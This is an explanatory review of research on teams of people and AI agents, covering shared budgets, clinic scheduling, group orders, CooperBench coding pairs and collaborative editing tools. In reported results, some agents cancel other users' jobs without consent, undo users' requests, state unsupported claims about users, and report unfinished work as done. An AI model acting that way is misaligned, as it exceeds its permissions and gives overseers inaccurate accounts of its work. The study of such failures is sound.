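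Students found the work less demanding with the chatbot or the agent than with Google, and had a better idea of what their partner was doing. But they did not finish sooner. Their conversations averaged 16 minutes with Google and about 20 with the web-searching agent. In interviews, 23 of the 80 students complained that the agent was slow, and 13 that it asked for too much clarification.

The reports were no better either. Reports written with Google scored 4.56 on a seven-point scale for how much relevant and specific information they contained, compared with 4.24 for the agent and 4.21 for the chatbot. This is weak evidence that the AI tools made the reports worse, because a language model did the scoring and Gong and colleagues do not mark the difference as statistically significant. They attribute part of the gap to a limit on the length of the AI's answers, which gave students less material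 than a web page would have.

Gong and colleagues found that reports students wrote with the chatbot or the agent shared less wording with other pairs' reports than those they wrote with Google, because students who searched the web often copied from the same pages. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advertising experiment, because Gong and colleagues compared exact strings of characters, while Ju and Aral compared meaning. Two reports can make the same points in the same order without sharing a phrase.

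Asking team members whether a new agent helps may therefore give a misleading answer. The students felt that their work had become easier, but their reports did not improve. People at Procter & Gamble made the opposite mistake. Those with AI wrote better proposals but were 9 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth. Maya would learn more by giving an outside reader one chapter from before the new agent joined and one from after, without saying which is which.

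### Comparing a team with its best member

A stricter test is whether a team does better than its best member would do alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this test to the pooled results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, such as judging whether an image is fake. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but few of the experiments included them.

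Ju and Aral cite the same analysis for a more favourable finding, that people with AI did better than people alone in 85 per cent of the studies. The two findings are compatible. If an AI system scores 90 on a task, a person scores 70 and the two together score 80, the combination does 10 points better than the person but 10 points worse than the AI. The gain matters to a manager who must involve a person for legal or ethical reasons, and the loss to one who could hand the whole task to the AI.

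The 2024 analysis is now mostly of historical interest, because its experiments came before language-model agents that can edit a shared document, and most involved a person who received a recommendation and made the decision. Its split between deciding and creating still suggests that a team should be cautious about treating its work as one kind of task. Maya's team creates when it drafts a chapter and decides when it chooses which rent figure to trust, and an extra member may help with one and not the other.

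#### Adding members to an agent that already does well

In simulated sessions, Kotalwar and colleagues had an agent answer 38 archaeology questions by analysing data files, first alone as a baseline and then with one or two simulated participants. They instructed one participant to act as a data specialist and the other to act as a researcher who checks that the answer fits the question. A language model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

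The agent alone averaged 0.71. With one simulated colleague it averaged 0.69 or 0.68, depending on which one, and with both it averaged 0.63. The team of three exchanged 6.1 messages per session and the teams of two only 3.5, so silence did not cause the drop. In one session, the task was to find the century in which house sizes and daggers had declined together for the second time. Both colleagues commented, but nothing required the agent to check its method against their comments, and it submitted an answer that used the wrong criterion. This is process loss, because the team had useful knowledge that was not used in the answer.

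Kotalwar and colleagues then added the shared memory and the approval steps. Before starting, the team wrote down in the memory who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the final answer would need. With both additions, the team of three averaged 0.76.

In the team of three, shared memory and approval steps each worked less well alone than together. Shared memory alone brought the score to 0.69, and approval steps alone brought it to 0.64. The two probably support each other, because a team that has written down who knows what can send each decision to the right approver. In the version with only approval steps, the researchers had assigned approvers in advance by type of action, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either part.

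The rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is the clearest effect in the study. The difference between 0.76 and the lone agent's 0.71 is much less certain, since each average has a standard error of about 0.05. These results suggest that structure made up for the performance lost by adding members, but the structured team may have been no better than the lone agent. The structured team of three also took more work to coordinate, exchanging 18 messages per session, three times as many as the unstructured team.

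Real people might add more than these simulated ones did. Every participant ran on the same model, so the "data specialist" and the "researcher" had different instructions but no knowledge that the agent lacked. A real colleague like Maya may know that a landlord survey stopped covering half the city last year. But the simulation also leaves out much of the delay that approval causes in an office, because a simulated approver answers as soon as its turn comes. If Tom has to approve every change to the rent tables, the figures that the data agent prepares on Tuesday night stay out of the report until he has read them.

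## Dividing the work and settling priorities between people's agents

Maya and Tom share both of their agents. Suppose instead that each had brought their own agent, and that the charity had paid for a fixed amount of language-model use that month. Maya's agent starts classifying ten years of rental adverts, which will take 70 per cent of the allowance. Tom's agent starts transcribing interviews with tenants, which will also take 70 per cent. Both agents are following their instructions, but if they carry on at the same pace, the allowance will run out before either finishes.

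Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, count a shared resource among three reasons why activities depend on each other, along with one activity needing another's output and two activities having to happen at related times. The most direct evidence on agents that share a resource comes from *Worse Together*, which covers 77 scenarios. In each one, several users make requests that a limited resource cannot fully satisfy. The researchers compared three arrangements:

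- a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them
- a silent team, in which each user has an agent and the agents cannot message one another
- a messaging team, in which each user has an agent and the agents can message one another.

The users are simulated with written requests and some replies from a script or a language model. The researchers chose tasks that current models can manage one at a time, so that a low score would point to poor coordination rather than a lack of skill. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

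| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 messaging team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 messaging team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (25 scenarios) | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic calendar (12 of 24 scenarios, with facts spread over several calls) | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
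| Group order or booking (25 scenarios) | Runs that honour one user's particular request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |
| Software release (3 scenarios) | Value of the changes released, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

The first three environments make up MAMUBench, a set of 74 scenarios that the researchers plan to release. Separate agents also use a lot of tokens, the units of text in which companies meter language models. Running all the arrangements through MAMUBench once takes about 5.4 billion tokens, and the messaging team alone accounts for about 3.4 billion of them.

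### One overnight budget and four researchers

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs waiting to run overnight on a shared budget of 100 million tokens. Nadia has 40 jobs that need 72 million tokens, and a product launch depends on the results. Viktor has ten runs for a paper, which need 54 million, but the later runs add less than the first few. Omar's 40 routine checks need 72 million, and he is happy to lose as many as necessary. Rosa's job has two stages that together need 90 million, and she can wait until Friday. In total, they want 288 million tokens, almost three times the budget.

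Every job starts automatically within the first 25 minutes and needs about 15 hours. If nobody intervenes, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours with nothing finished. An agent therefore can't protect its user by doing nothing. Somebody has to stop some of the jobs early, because the tokens a stopped job has already used are lost.

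The score is the value of the jobs finished by morning, divided by the value of the best set of jobs that the budget could have covered. Each of Nadia's and Omar's jobs has a basic value of 0.4. Viktor's first finished run is worth 2.6, his second 2.0, his third 1.7, and so on down to 0.15 for the tenth. Each of Rosa's stages is worth 12. The researchers then multiply each value by a weight for that user's priority.

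Suppose the weights are 3 for Nadia, 2 for Viktor and 1 each for Omar and Rosa. The best plan is to finish all of Nadia's jobs (40 × 0.4 × 3 = 48) and five of Viktor's runs (8.15 × 2 = 16.3). This uses 99 million tokens and is worth 64.3. A team that finished only 20 of Nadia's jobs and two of Viktor's runs would earn 24 + 9.2 = 33.2 and score 33.2 / 64.3, or 52 per cent.

The agents never see these values and have to work out the priorities from what the users write. The exact values are somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. The number of scenarios in which the coordinator won hardly changed.

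Across all 25 scenarios, silent teams reached 7 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. Their agents could see everyone's jobs and the remaining budget on a dashboard, so they had enough information to make cuts. But an agent that cut its own user's jobs could not be sure that the others would do the same.

The low scores may also reflect how tight the budgets were. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) examines agents that compete for a resource without knowing its limit or the number of other agents. More sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group depending on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. A silent team might therefore do much better with a looser budget.

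The coordinator reached only 64 per cent with Opus 5, even though it had all the requests. Using separate agents can explain only the further drop to 30 per cent. The gap also depends on the model and the number of users. With Opus 5, the coordinator beat the messaging team in all 22 scenarios that produced usable results, but with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max it won only 18 of 25. The coordinator's lead was clearest with eight or sixteen users.

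### When no agent takes charge of the cuts

As the messaging teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Inactive agents aren't necessarily a problem, since one active agent could stop all of Omar's jobs. But the lower scores of larger teams were most strongly associated with tokens used on jobs that never finished, which suggests that the active agents didn't make the cuts in time. The comparison is only suggestive, because teams of different sizes worked on different scenarios.

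Some agents made cuts by cancelling other users' jobs. The system let any agent cancel any job and recorded which agent had done it. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled other users' jobs without agreement or notice an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Omar's jobs probably should have stopped, but he had asked to be told which ones, so a good result for the group could still leave him with a justified complaint. The comparison between models also needs some caution, because Sonnet 5 judged whether each job's owner had consented, nobody checked its judgments against human ones, and the research was part of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

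The researchers then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, while each user kept their own agent. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it only advised. Every version improved the score at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

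This comparison favours the lead. Every lead was told to put the budget where it would do "the most good per token" and not to give each team an equal share, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." Part of the lead's advantage probably came from the clearer instruction, and a coordinator with the same instruction might have matched the lead. Technical errors also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs in which the lead ranked by value and had sole control.

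Another option is to have an agent estimate what each task needs and an ordinary algorithm divide the budget. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments in which an agent estimated how the quality of each task in a project would rise with spending, and an algorithm then chose the split that gave the highest overall quality. The results came closer to the quality reached with an unlimited budget than when an agent split the money directly, and the advantage grew as budgets tightened and projects became more complex.

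An algorithm would suit Maya and Tom's allowance if they agreed on how much the adverts and the interviews were each worth to the report. The experiments covered a single project with one measure of quality. Nadia and Viktor have no common measure, so somebody would have to set the weights before the algorithm could run.

### A priority order for a software release

In the release scenarios, each of four users wants an agent to repair a change to a shared program and get it into the next release. Each change must pass automatic checks, and there isn't enough machine time to check all four. In the hardest scenario, the checks need 130 minutes and only 105 remain. The agents therefore compete for checking time, which is a separate problem from clashing code changes.

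Every agent had instructions to get the most valuable set of changes into the release. But for any two changes that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the coordinator. Each team agent could read in its own user's message why that user's change mattered, but had to learn about the other changes through comments. The coordinator had all four messages from the start.

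The researchers tried several remedies. These are the scores for the hardest scenario, as a percentage of the best possible plan:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Messaging team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead that has no written guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team that knows the release manager's priority order | 97 | 67 |
| Team that knows the order and must drop the last change | 83 | 95 |
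| Team and lead that know the order | 45 | 67 |
| Team and lead that know the order, with the lead dropping the last change | 95 | 96 |

The lead that worked well with the computing budget made results worse here when it had no guidance. It did well only with a priority order and an instruction to drop the last change at once. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents needed only a stated order, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed to know that the last change was excluded. The versions with a stated order had only four or five runs each in this scenario, so the difference between 97 and 83 for Opus 5 may be due to chance.

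Someone has to set the order of priorities, and in these scenarios a release manager had already done so. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a similar division of labour, in which people set the strategy and Claude carries it out, although the company is describing a product it sells. For Maya, this could be one line in the team's document saying that the interviews come before the adverts if the allowance can't cover both.

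### Facts that an agent has but does not use

The clinic scenarios begin with a full calendar. Patients call during the morning, and some need an appointment that day. To fit one of them in, an agent has to rebook a patient who has a routine appointment and let that patient know. In the team arrangements, each caller has an agent, so there are between 17 and 52 agents.

In one scenario, Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, rings to postpone next week's blood test. Later, his daughter Karen rings about her inhaler, reaches a different agent, and mentions that a dentist has put her father on an antibiotic. According to Dennis's record, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. Neither call sounds urgent, but together they mean he should come in for a test today.

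This scattering of facts was the main problem for GPT-5.6-sol. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, its messaging team succeeded with 93 per cent of urgent patients and its coordinator with 97 per cent. When the facts were scattered, which is a kind of hidden profile, the team's success rate fell to 57 per cent and the coordinator's only to 93 per cent.

Opus 5's team, by contrast, trailed the coordinator by about the same amount whether or not the facts were scattered. In 80 per cent of the scattered cases it missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the morning, and in 57 per cent the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and better sharing of information would not have fixed those cases.

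Messaging made some teams perform worse. Opus 5's silent team succeeded with 81 per cent of urgent patients, compared with 69.5 per cent for its messaging team in the same runs. The silent agents could still pass on information through a shared calendar and shared patient notes.

Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) also found in *CalBench* that more communication did not go with better results among assistants that scheduled meetings around private calendars. But assistants that withheld information to protect their users' privacy could leave the others unable to share out inconvenient times fairly. A shared record would not solve this problem if people were unwilling to put that information in it.

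The remedy in the clinic was a fixed procedure, and the most effective version had three rules. Agents had to offer urgent patients an appointment that day, act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent with Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5.

Both teams then did better than their coordinators, which scored 84.3 and 74.2 per cent. But the coordinators did not receive the new rules, so the result doesn't show that a team would beat a coordinator that had the same rules. The researchers had also kept only clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80 per cent, which may have made the original gap look larger.

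### Messages that arrive after the order has gone in

In the group bookings, one user makes a request that affects everyone else. For example, four colleagues are ordering dinner with a $92 limit. Darius has coeliac disease and loves an expensive gluten-free menu, but he has left a note asking the team not to spend the budget on it, because two gluten-free side dishes will do and he wants the others to eat properly. Following his note brings the order to $91.90.

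The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the messaging team. Across four models, an agent in the messaging team had sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94 to 99 per cent of completed runs, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Agents received messages only after finishing their current turn, so the ordering agent could place the order before seeing the request. The final order honoured the request in 56 to 68 per cent of runs in which that agent had seen it, and in 19 to 36 per cent of runs in which it had not.

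Agents also undid one another's choices. In 65 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the user's request, such as removing a dish the user had asked for. In one run, Sonnet 5 agents made 519 such edits.

In 58 per cent of Opus 5 runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5 runs, at least one agent also stated something about a user as fact that none of its information supported. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its labels against human judgment. An unsupported claim about a colleague's health or wishes matters in itself, but it's unclear how much these claims hurt the orders. Only 41 per cent of Opus 5 runs contained one before the order went in.

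Written rules were less effective here than in the clinic. The researchers told agents not to order until everyone had chosen something, and not to change another person's items before getting a message from that person's agent. With these rules, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 58 per cent of runs, up from 44 per cent, and Sonnet 5 agents in 61 per cent, up from 37 per cent. But agents still made more than 90 per cent of the harmful edits to other people's items before getting any such message.

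A change to the ordering system worked better than the written rules. The researchers reran runs in which the team had failed, partly to see how many would succeed by chance. With Opus 5, 45.5 per cent succeeded with no changes, and practically the same share, 47.4 per cent, succeeded when only a lead could place the order. When the system blocked an order until the agent placing it had read its waiting messages, 73.1 per cent succeeded. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 5 were 30.3, 29.4 and 62.3 per cent.

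A lead cannot help if it places the order before reading its messages, and forcing it to read them first addresses that problem. But forced reading would do little for the Opus 5 clinic agents, which often had the facts and still booked the wrong day. It also requires a specific action that the software can block, such as placing an order or publishing a report. Maya and Tom's agents spend the allowance continuously, so there is no single action to block.

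### If the people were present and shared a goal

The users in *Worse Together* write their requests and then take little further part, so their agents have to settle almost every conflict themselves. In the dinner scenario, the users are all in meetings and tell their agents to make any decisions without them. In the budget scenario, Nadia's follow-up messages come from a script, and Claude Opus 5 writes her answers to questions the script doesn't cover.

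People who were present could supply some of what the teams lacked. Nadia and Viktor might agree in two minutes that her jobs come first, which would give their agents the kind of priority order that helped so much in the release scenarios. They could also reverse an agent's decision to stop a colleague's job if they noticed it, but the jobs run overnight, when nobody may be watching. Making agents wait for permission has drawbacks too, judging by the approval steps in Kotalwar and colleagues' simulated teams.

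The users also have separate goals. Nadia gains nothing if Viktor's paper goes well, whereas Maya and Tom both want a good report. The release scenarios are closer to Maya and Tom's situation, because the agents had instructions to get the most valuable set of changes into one release. The gap between coordinator and team was also smaller in these scenarios than in the budget or group booking scenarios. That fits the idea that a common goal helps, but there were only three release scenarios, and they differed from the others in many other ways.

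A common goal can bring a different risk. Anthropic tested simulated consultancy and software teams in which agents with different roles worked towards one goal. The teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Maya's agents might therefore stop competing over the allowance but agree on a shortcut she would reject, such as using tenants' interviews without their consent.

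There is little evidence from real people. *TeamBench* (2026) reports 40 sessions with 18 people, who worked alone, in groups of three, or individually with two agents. Apart from a lack of time, people most often blamed failure on information being split between the specification and the files they were working on. This suggests that people also struggle when nobody sees the whole task. They rarely blamed missed checks, although agents in the checking role approved faulty work 49 per cent of the time. The human answers are self-reports, so they may leave out errors that people did not notice. No session combined several people with several agents.

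Maya's original arrangement avoids part of the problem. Her two agents have different jobs and take requests from everyone, so the data agent acts as a coordinator for anything involving the figures. If Maya and Tom want incompatible tables, both requests reach the same agent. That agent still has to handle two users fairly, and *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* describes such agents as designed for a single user. A coordinator also has to see everybody's requests, which may be unacceptable if the users work for different organisations.

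### Choosing tasks together in ChatCollab

*ChatCollab* (Klieger, Charitsis and colleagues, 2024), an older system, gave people and agents the same way of taking up work. They shared a single Slack channel, where anyone could post a message or a file. An administrator first gave each member a role, such as chief executive, product manager or developer. Each agent checked a shared record of events at intervals and, when something new appeared, decided whether to write a message, produce a file or do nothing. It could see when another agent was typing, and it paused for a random 3 to 15 seconds between decisions, partly to give people a chance to speak.

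The 2025 framework *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* instead uses a central allocator. It describes each task by what it requires and each person or agent by what they can do, then assigns each task to exactly one of them, taking into account existing workload and demands on human attention. This could prevent Maya's and Tom's agents from both doing the same job. In ChatCollab, avoiding duplication depends on how each member interprets the conversation.

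ChatCollab's agents chose when to act, but within a division of labour that people had already written. Klieger and colleagues describe a developer agent that waited for the product manager's requirements before it wrote any code, and they stress that this behaviour was not preset. But the agent's instructions told it to wait for them, and the team's common instructions set out the same sequence.

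In the main tests, GPT-4 agents acted as the chief executive, product manager and developer, and one person acted as the client. The task was to build a game of noughts and crosses. In the runs used to study teamwork, the client followed a script, greeting the agents after ten seconds, giving them the requirements, answering their questions and asking for a progress report if work stalled. Researchers also tried the other roles to confirm that the system worked with a person in them.

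ChatCollab's games were as good as or better than those from three earlier multi-agent systems on a checklist of features and code quality. The comparison tested the software more than teamwork between people and agents, since the only person was a client with a script, and Klieger and colleagues had not yet run a user study. The project also had one client, one developer and no budget limit, so it did not test a situation like that of Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, whose jobs could not all finish.

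## Working on the same document or codebase

A clear division of work can stop two members from taking the same job, but their work still has to be combined in one file. Members may duplicate work, as when the data agent and the drafting agent both build a chart of rents by district. They may also overwrite one another's changes. Suppose the drafting agent reads the chapter at 9:55 and begins revising its copy, and Tom corrects a figure in the original at 10:00. When the agent saves its version, it replaces Tom's correction with the old figure.

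Changes that are each correct on their own can conflict. If the data agent converts the main table from monthly to weekly rents while Tom writes a paragraph that quotes monthly ones, the chapter's text and table no longer match, even though both worked carefully. Members also lose track of who did what and why. A week after someone removes Northside from the table, nobody can say who did it or whether there was a good reason.

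Software handles some of these problems better than others. Programmers usually work on separate copies of a codebase and merge them with a version control program such as Git, which records who changed each line and reports a conflict when two people have changed the same lines. But Git does not detect that a weekly table and a monthly paragraph are inconsistent, because they are in different places, and it records the reason for a change only if somebody writes it down.

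### Editing while an agent is working

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a person edits something that an agent is still working on. In its first study, 10 professional designers made web pages in the design program Figma. They gave an agent spoken requests and watched it work step by step on the same canvas.

Watching the agent work made designers want to join in, because they could see where it had misunderstood and where showing it what they wanted would be quicker than explaining. But the agent tracked changes to the canvas without distinguishing its own from the designer's, so it sometimes misread or reversed the designer's edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards.

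Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, with three new components. The first identifies what the designer changed while the agent was idle. The second lists the designer's changes separately from the agent's during the work. The third revises the agent's plan only if the designer's changes conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Designers could also stop CLEO or give it new instructions partway through.

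Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks, then returned to watch recordings of their sessions and explain what they had been doing. The sessions contained 255 turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one request.

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70% |
| Worked on something else | 69% |
| Worked on the design alongside the agent | 34% |
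| Gave spoken guidance or a new task | 27% |
| Stopped the agent | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because designers often did several of these things in one turn. When working alongside the agent, a designer might finish a part it had not reached, copy a half-finished element for use elsewhere, or change one item to show the agent how to treat the rest.

Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do with a type of task watched it work, often until it finished. Those who did know left it alone if their own work mattered more, and came back to watch when their own work was nearly done. Designers stepped in only after watching for a while, and Son and colleagues identified six triggers for stepping in.

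| Trigger | What the designer might do | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the agent's work dropped | Join in, give guidance or stop the agent | 15% |
| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | Give the task or stop the agent | 15% |
| The designer wanted to see or use results sooner | Join in | 15% |
| The agent had misunderstood the task | Join in, give guidance or stop the agent | 11% |
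| The design was ready for fine detail | Join in | 10% |
| The agent's unfinished work suggested an idea | Join in | 4% |

How designers responded depended partly on how easily they could explain the change. They adjusted spacing by hand because it was hard to describe, and gave spoken guidance when a verbal explanation was enough. They stopped the agent when they didn't know how to correct it or thought it couldn't do the task. Some did nothing because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden.

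Better agents would probably remove some of these triggers because they would make fewer mistakes. But the three triggers that led people only to join in had little to do with mistakes, so people may still want to edit alongside an agent that works well.

The study describes how designers behaved and doesn't show that CLEO led to better web pages. Each canvas also had only one person and one agent. In Maya's document, an agent like CLEO would have to distinguish Maya's edits from Tom's and the other agent's, then decide whose edits should change its plan.

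### How CooperBench pairs coding tasks

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work without people on separate copies of a program and merge them at the end. Their changes can clash, whereas the agents in the software release scenarios described earlier competed for checking time.

The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. The researchers started from real improvements by programmers and wrote other features that someone might want at the same time. They wrote tests for each feature and a combined solution that passed all of them, which confirmed that the features could work together. Each task pairs two features. In 77 per cent of tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict, so the agents have to coordinate. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

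Each agent receives a description of one feature and its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time but cannot see the partner's description or files. When both have finished, software merges their changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests. For comparison, a single agent receives both descriptions and implements both features.

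Khatua and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. Across all five models, pairs did 30 per cent worse than single agents on average. The Qwen models lost less by working in pairs, but they were much weaker alone.

Part of this gap exists because the single agent reads both descriptions at the start. Maya and Tom can both read the whole outline of their report, which should help them. Khatua and colleagues contrast the result with human teams, which they say usually benefit from extra members, but they didn't test human pairs on these tasks.

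In another small test, on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. If each extra agent brought another feature, some of that fall would reflect having more features to get right.

### Expectations, commitments and messages

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Their messages reduced clashes between edited lines, but pairs that could message each other were not significantly more successful than pairs that couldn't. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between agreeing on where each agent will edit and agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use.

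The researchers read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent knew where its partner would add a setting but wrote its own code as if the setting would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

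These shares represent only 21, 16 and 13 runs, and sorting the runs required judgment, so the order could change in another sample. But only about a quarter of the failures were mainly breakdowns in communication, which suggests that more messages would not have prevented most of them. Expectation failures are closer to a missing shared mental model, because the agent had the information but did not use it to predict the state of the code.

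Working on separate copies also made it hard for agents to check each other's promises. An agent that read "I added the check" could not open its partner's file to confirm it. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that models learn in training to doubt claims they can't verify, which makes it harder for them to rely on a partner.

Pairs had fewer conflicts when they were specific early on. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs where the first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5 per cent of runs where it didn't. In successful runs, agents sometimes named the exact lines each would edit, or both confirmed who would do what. In other successful runs, one agent set out two complete plans and the other picked one. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* lists similar remedies, including contract-like agreements, ways to verify that agents have kept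 their commitments, and periodic checks on how well the code fits together.

### Newer models on the same tasks

The gap has narrowed since January 2026. In May, the benchmark's project site, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5, which have not gone through peer review:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents share their changes through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
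| Two agents share a task list and notes, and one of them merges the work | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Two equal agents now did only slightly worse than one. The newer agents could also fetch each other's changes through Git, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the model. But in 32 per cent of pairs, fetching changes led both agents to end up with identical code, because they copied from each other until only one feature was left.

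The best arrangement gave one of the two agents the extra job of merging the changes and rerunning the tests, which typically took about two minutes after its partner had finished. In a smaller test, passes fell from 31 out of 50 to 15 out of 46 when the shared notes were removed, and to 20 out of 48 when the task list was removed. Maya's team could similarly have one member read the whole chapter after the others have finished, though that member would become a bottleneck.

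The size of the advantage is uncertain. CooperBench's June report, *CooperAgents* (2026), cites 48 per cent for one agent and 62 per cent for the team, a gap of 14 points, compared with 5 in the project's May report. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If those tasks are broken, the earlier percentages probably understate what agents can do, whether alone or in pairs. On 47 tasks with the same model, the paper's own two-agent system passed 28 and a single agent passed 26, a difference too small to show which is better.

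Other results suggest that the effect of a team depends on the model. In *TeamBench*, which divides a task between agents with different roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher in a team than alone. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test, gained only 2.2 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4. A team can supply planning that an agent lacks, but when the agent could already do most of the task, the team also adds ways to fail.

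Another proposal is to have agents declare what they intend to change before they start. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system that uses these declarations to decide whether two changes may go ahead at the same time. Its main test, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, was planned but not yet run when the paper came out.

### Discussions attached to a passage

CooperBench agents sent messages through a separate channel, so they had to specify which lines they meant. *DocuTeam* attaches each discussion to the passage it concerns. When the user changes a paragraph, the system waits two seconds and then asks at least three agents to score, from 0 to 1, how much the paragraph needs new ideas, a discussion or an evaluation. If the average score for any of the three exceeds 0.75, the agents start a discussion.

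A small bubble then appears beside the paragraph with a one-line summary. The user can ignore it, open the full discussion, send a message, or add and remove agents. A moderator agent decides who speaks next and can ask the user a question when the discussion depends on what they want. The user can drag a suggestion they like into the document, and the system adapts it to the surrounding text. The agents can therefore start discussions and object to what the user has written, but they can't change the document themselves.

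The 20 participants each improved two event plans, one with DocuTeam and one with a more conventional version. In that version, the same kind of agents talked in a side panel and only the user could start a discussion. Independent raters judged the DocuTeam plans more novel, relevant and specific. With DocuTeam, participants sent 46 per cent fewer messages to steer the agents and made 39 per cent more changes to the document.

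Participants' overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the two versions. They said they had more information to process but spent less effort managing the agents. The versions differed in several ways, so the study cannot show whether the gains came from attaching discussions to passages, letting agents start them, or making it easier to move ideas into the text.

The bubbles might also help a team of several people see why a passage changed, since the discussion stays beside it. But Maya and Tom could each drag a different suggestion into the same paragraph. Nobody has tested DocuTeam with two people.

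### More output than a team can absorb

In DocuTeam, one person read everything the agents produced and decided what to use. A team of people who each use AI privately has to share that job. Sankaran and Banerjee (*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, 2026) gave three teams of four applied AI researchers 100 minutes to produce a research paper. The researchers could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, but as personal tools rather than as agents that belonged to the team.

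All three teams said they struggled to take in what the tools produced. One described "a lot of information to consume" and difficulty combining outputs that members had generated separately. In the same team, Claude wrote a summary full of unexplained acronyms, which other members could not follow. Another team decided not to use AI to design its experiment.

Sankaran and Banerjee identify two problems. Team members produced material faster than the team could evaluate it, and made decisions in private sessions that their colleagues couldn't see. One participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". When asked what they would change, the teams wanted to work through the stages in sequence, and none asked for a stronger model.

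Observers recorded 33 uses of AI. Teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may still have checked those results, since members may have made decisions privately or the observers may have been too busy to note them.

Sankaran and Banerjee caution that the sprint had no teams without AI, so the deadline, unclear roles or inexperience with this way of working could explain the same problems. All the participants came from one organisation, and nobody independently scored the papers. These results therefore do not fully support the subtitle's claim that the AI worked and the research didn't. An automated system did produce a complete draft from the same research question in the remaining time, but nobody scored that either.

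They propose a follow-up that would compare existing tools with a system that shares members' working context and makes the team stop to evaluate results together. Maya and Tom could try a simple version by agreeing that no AI-written passage enters the report until a second person has read it.

### Why shared understanding has to be renewed

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that a shared folder with every file and decision doesn't solve the problem of lost reasons, because a record can stay the same while the work around it changes. A note to use the statistics office's figures may be sensible when it is written but wrong once the office withdraws them. A colleague who heard about the withdrawal in a meeting would know to ignore the note, but an agent that reads only the folder would follow it.

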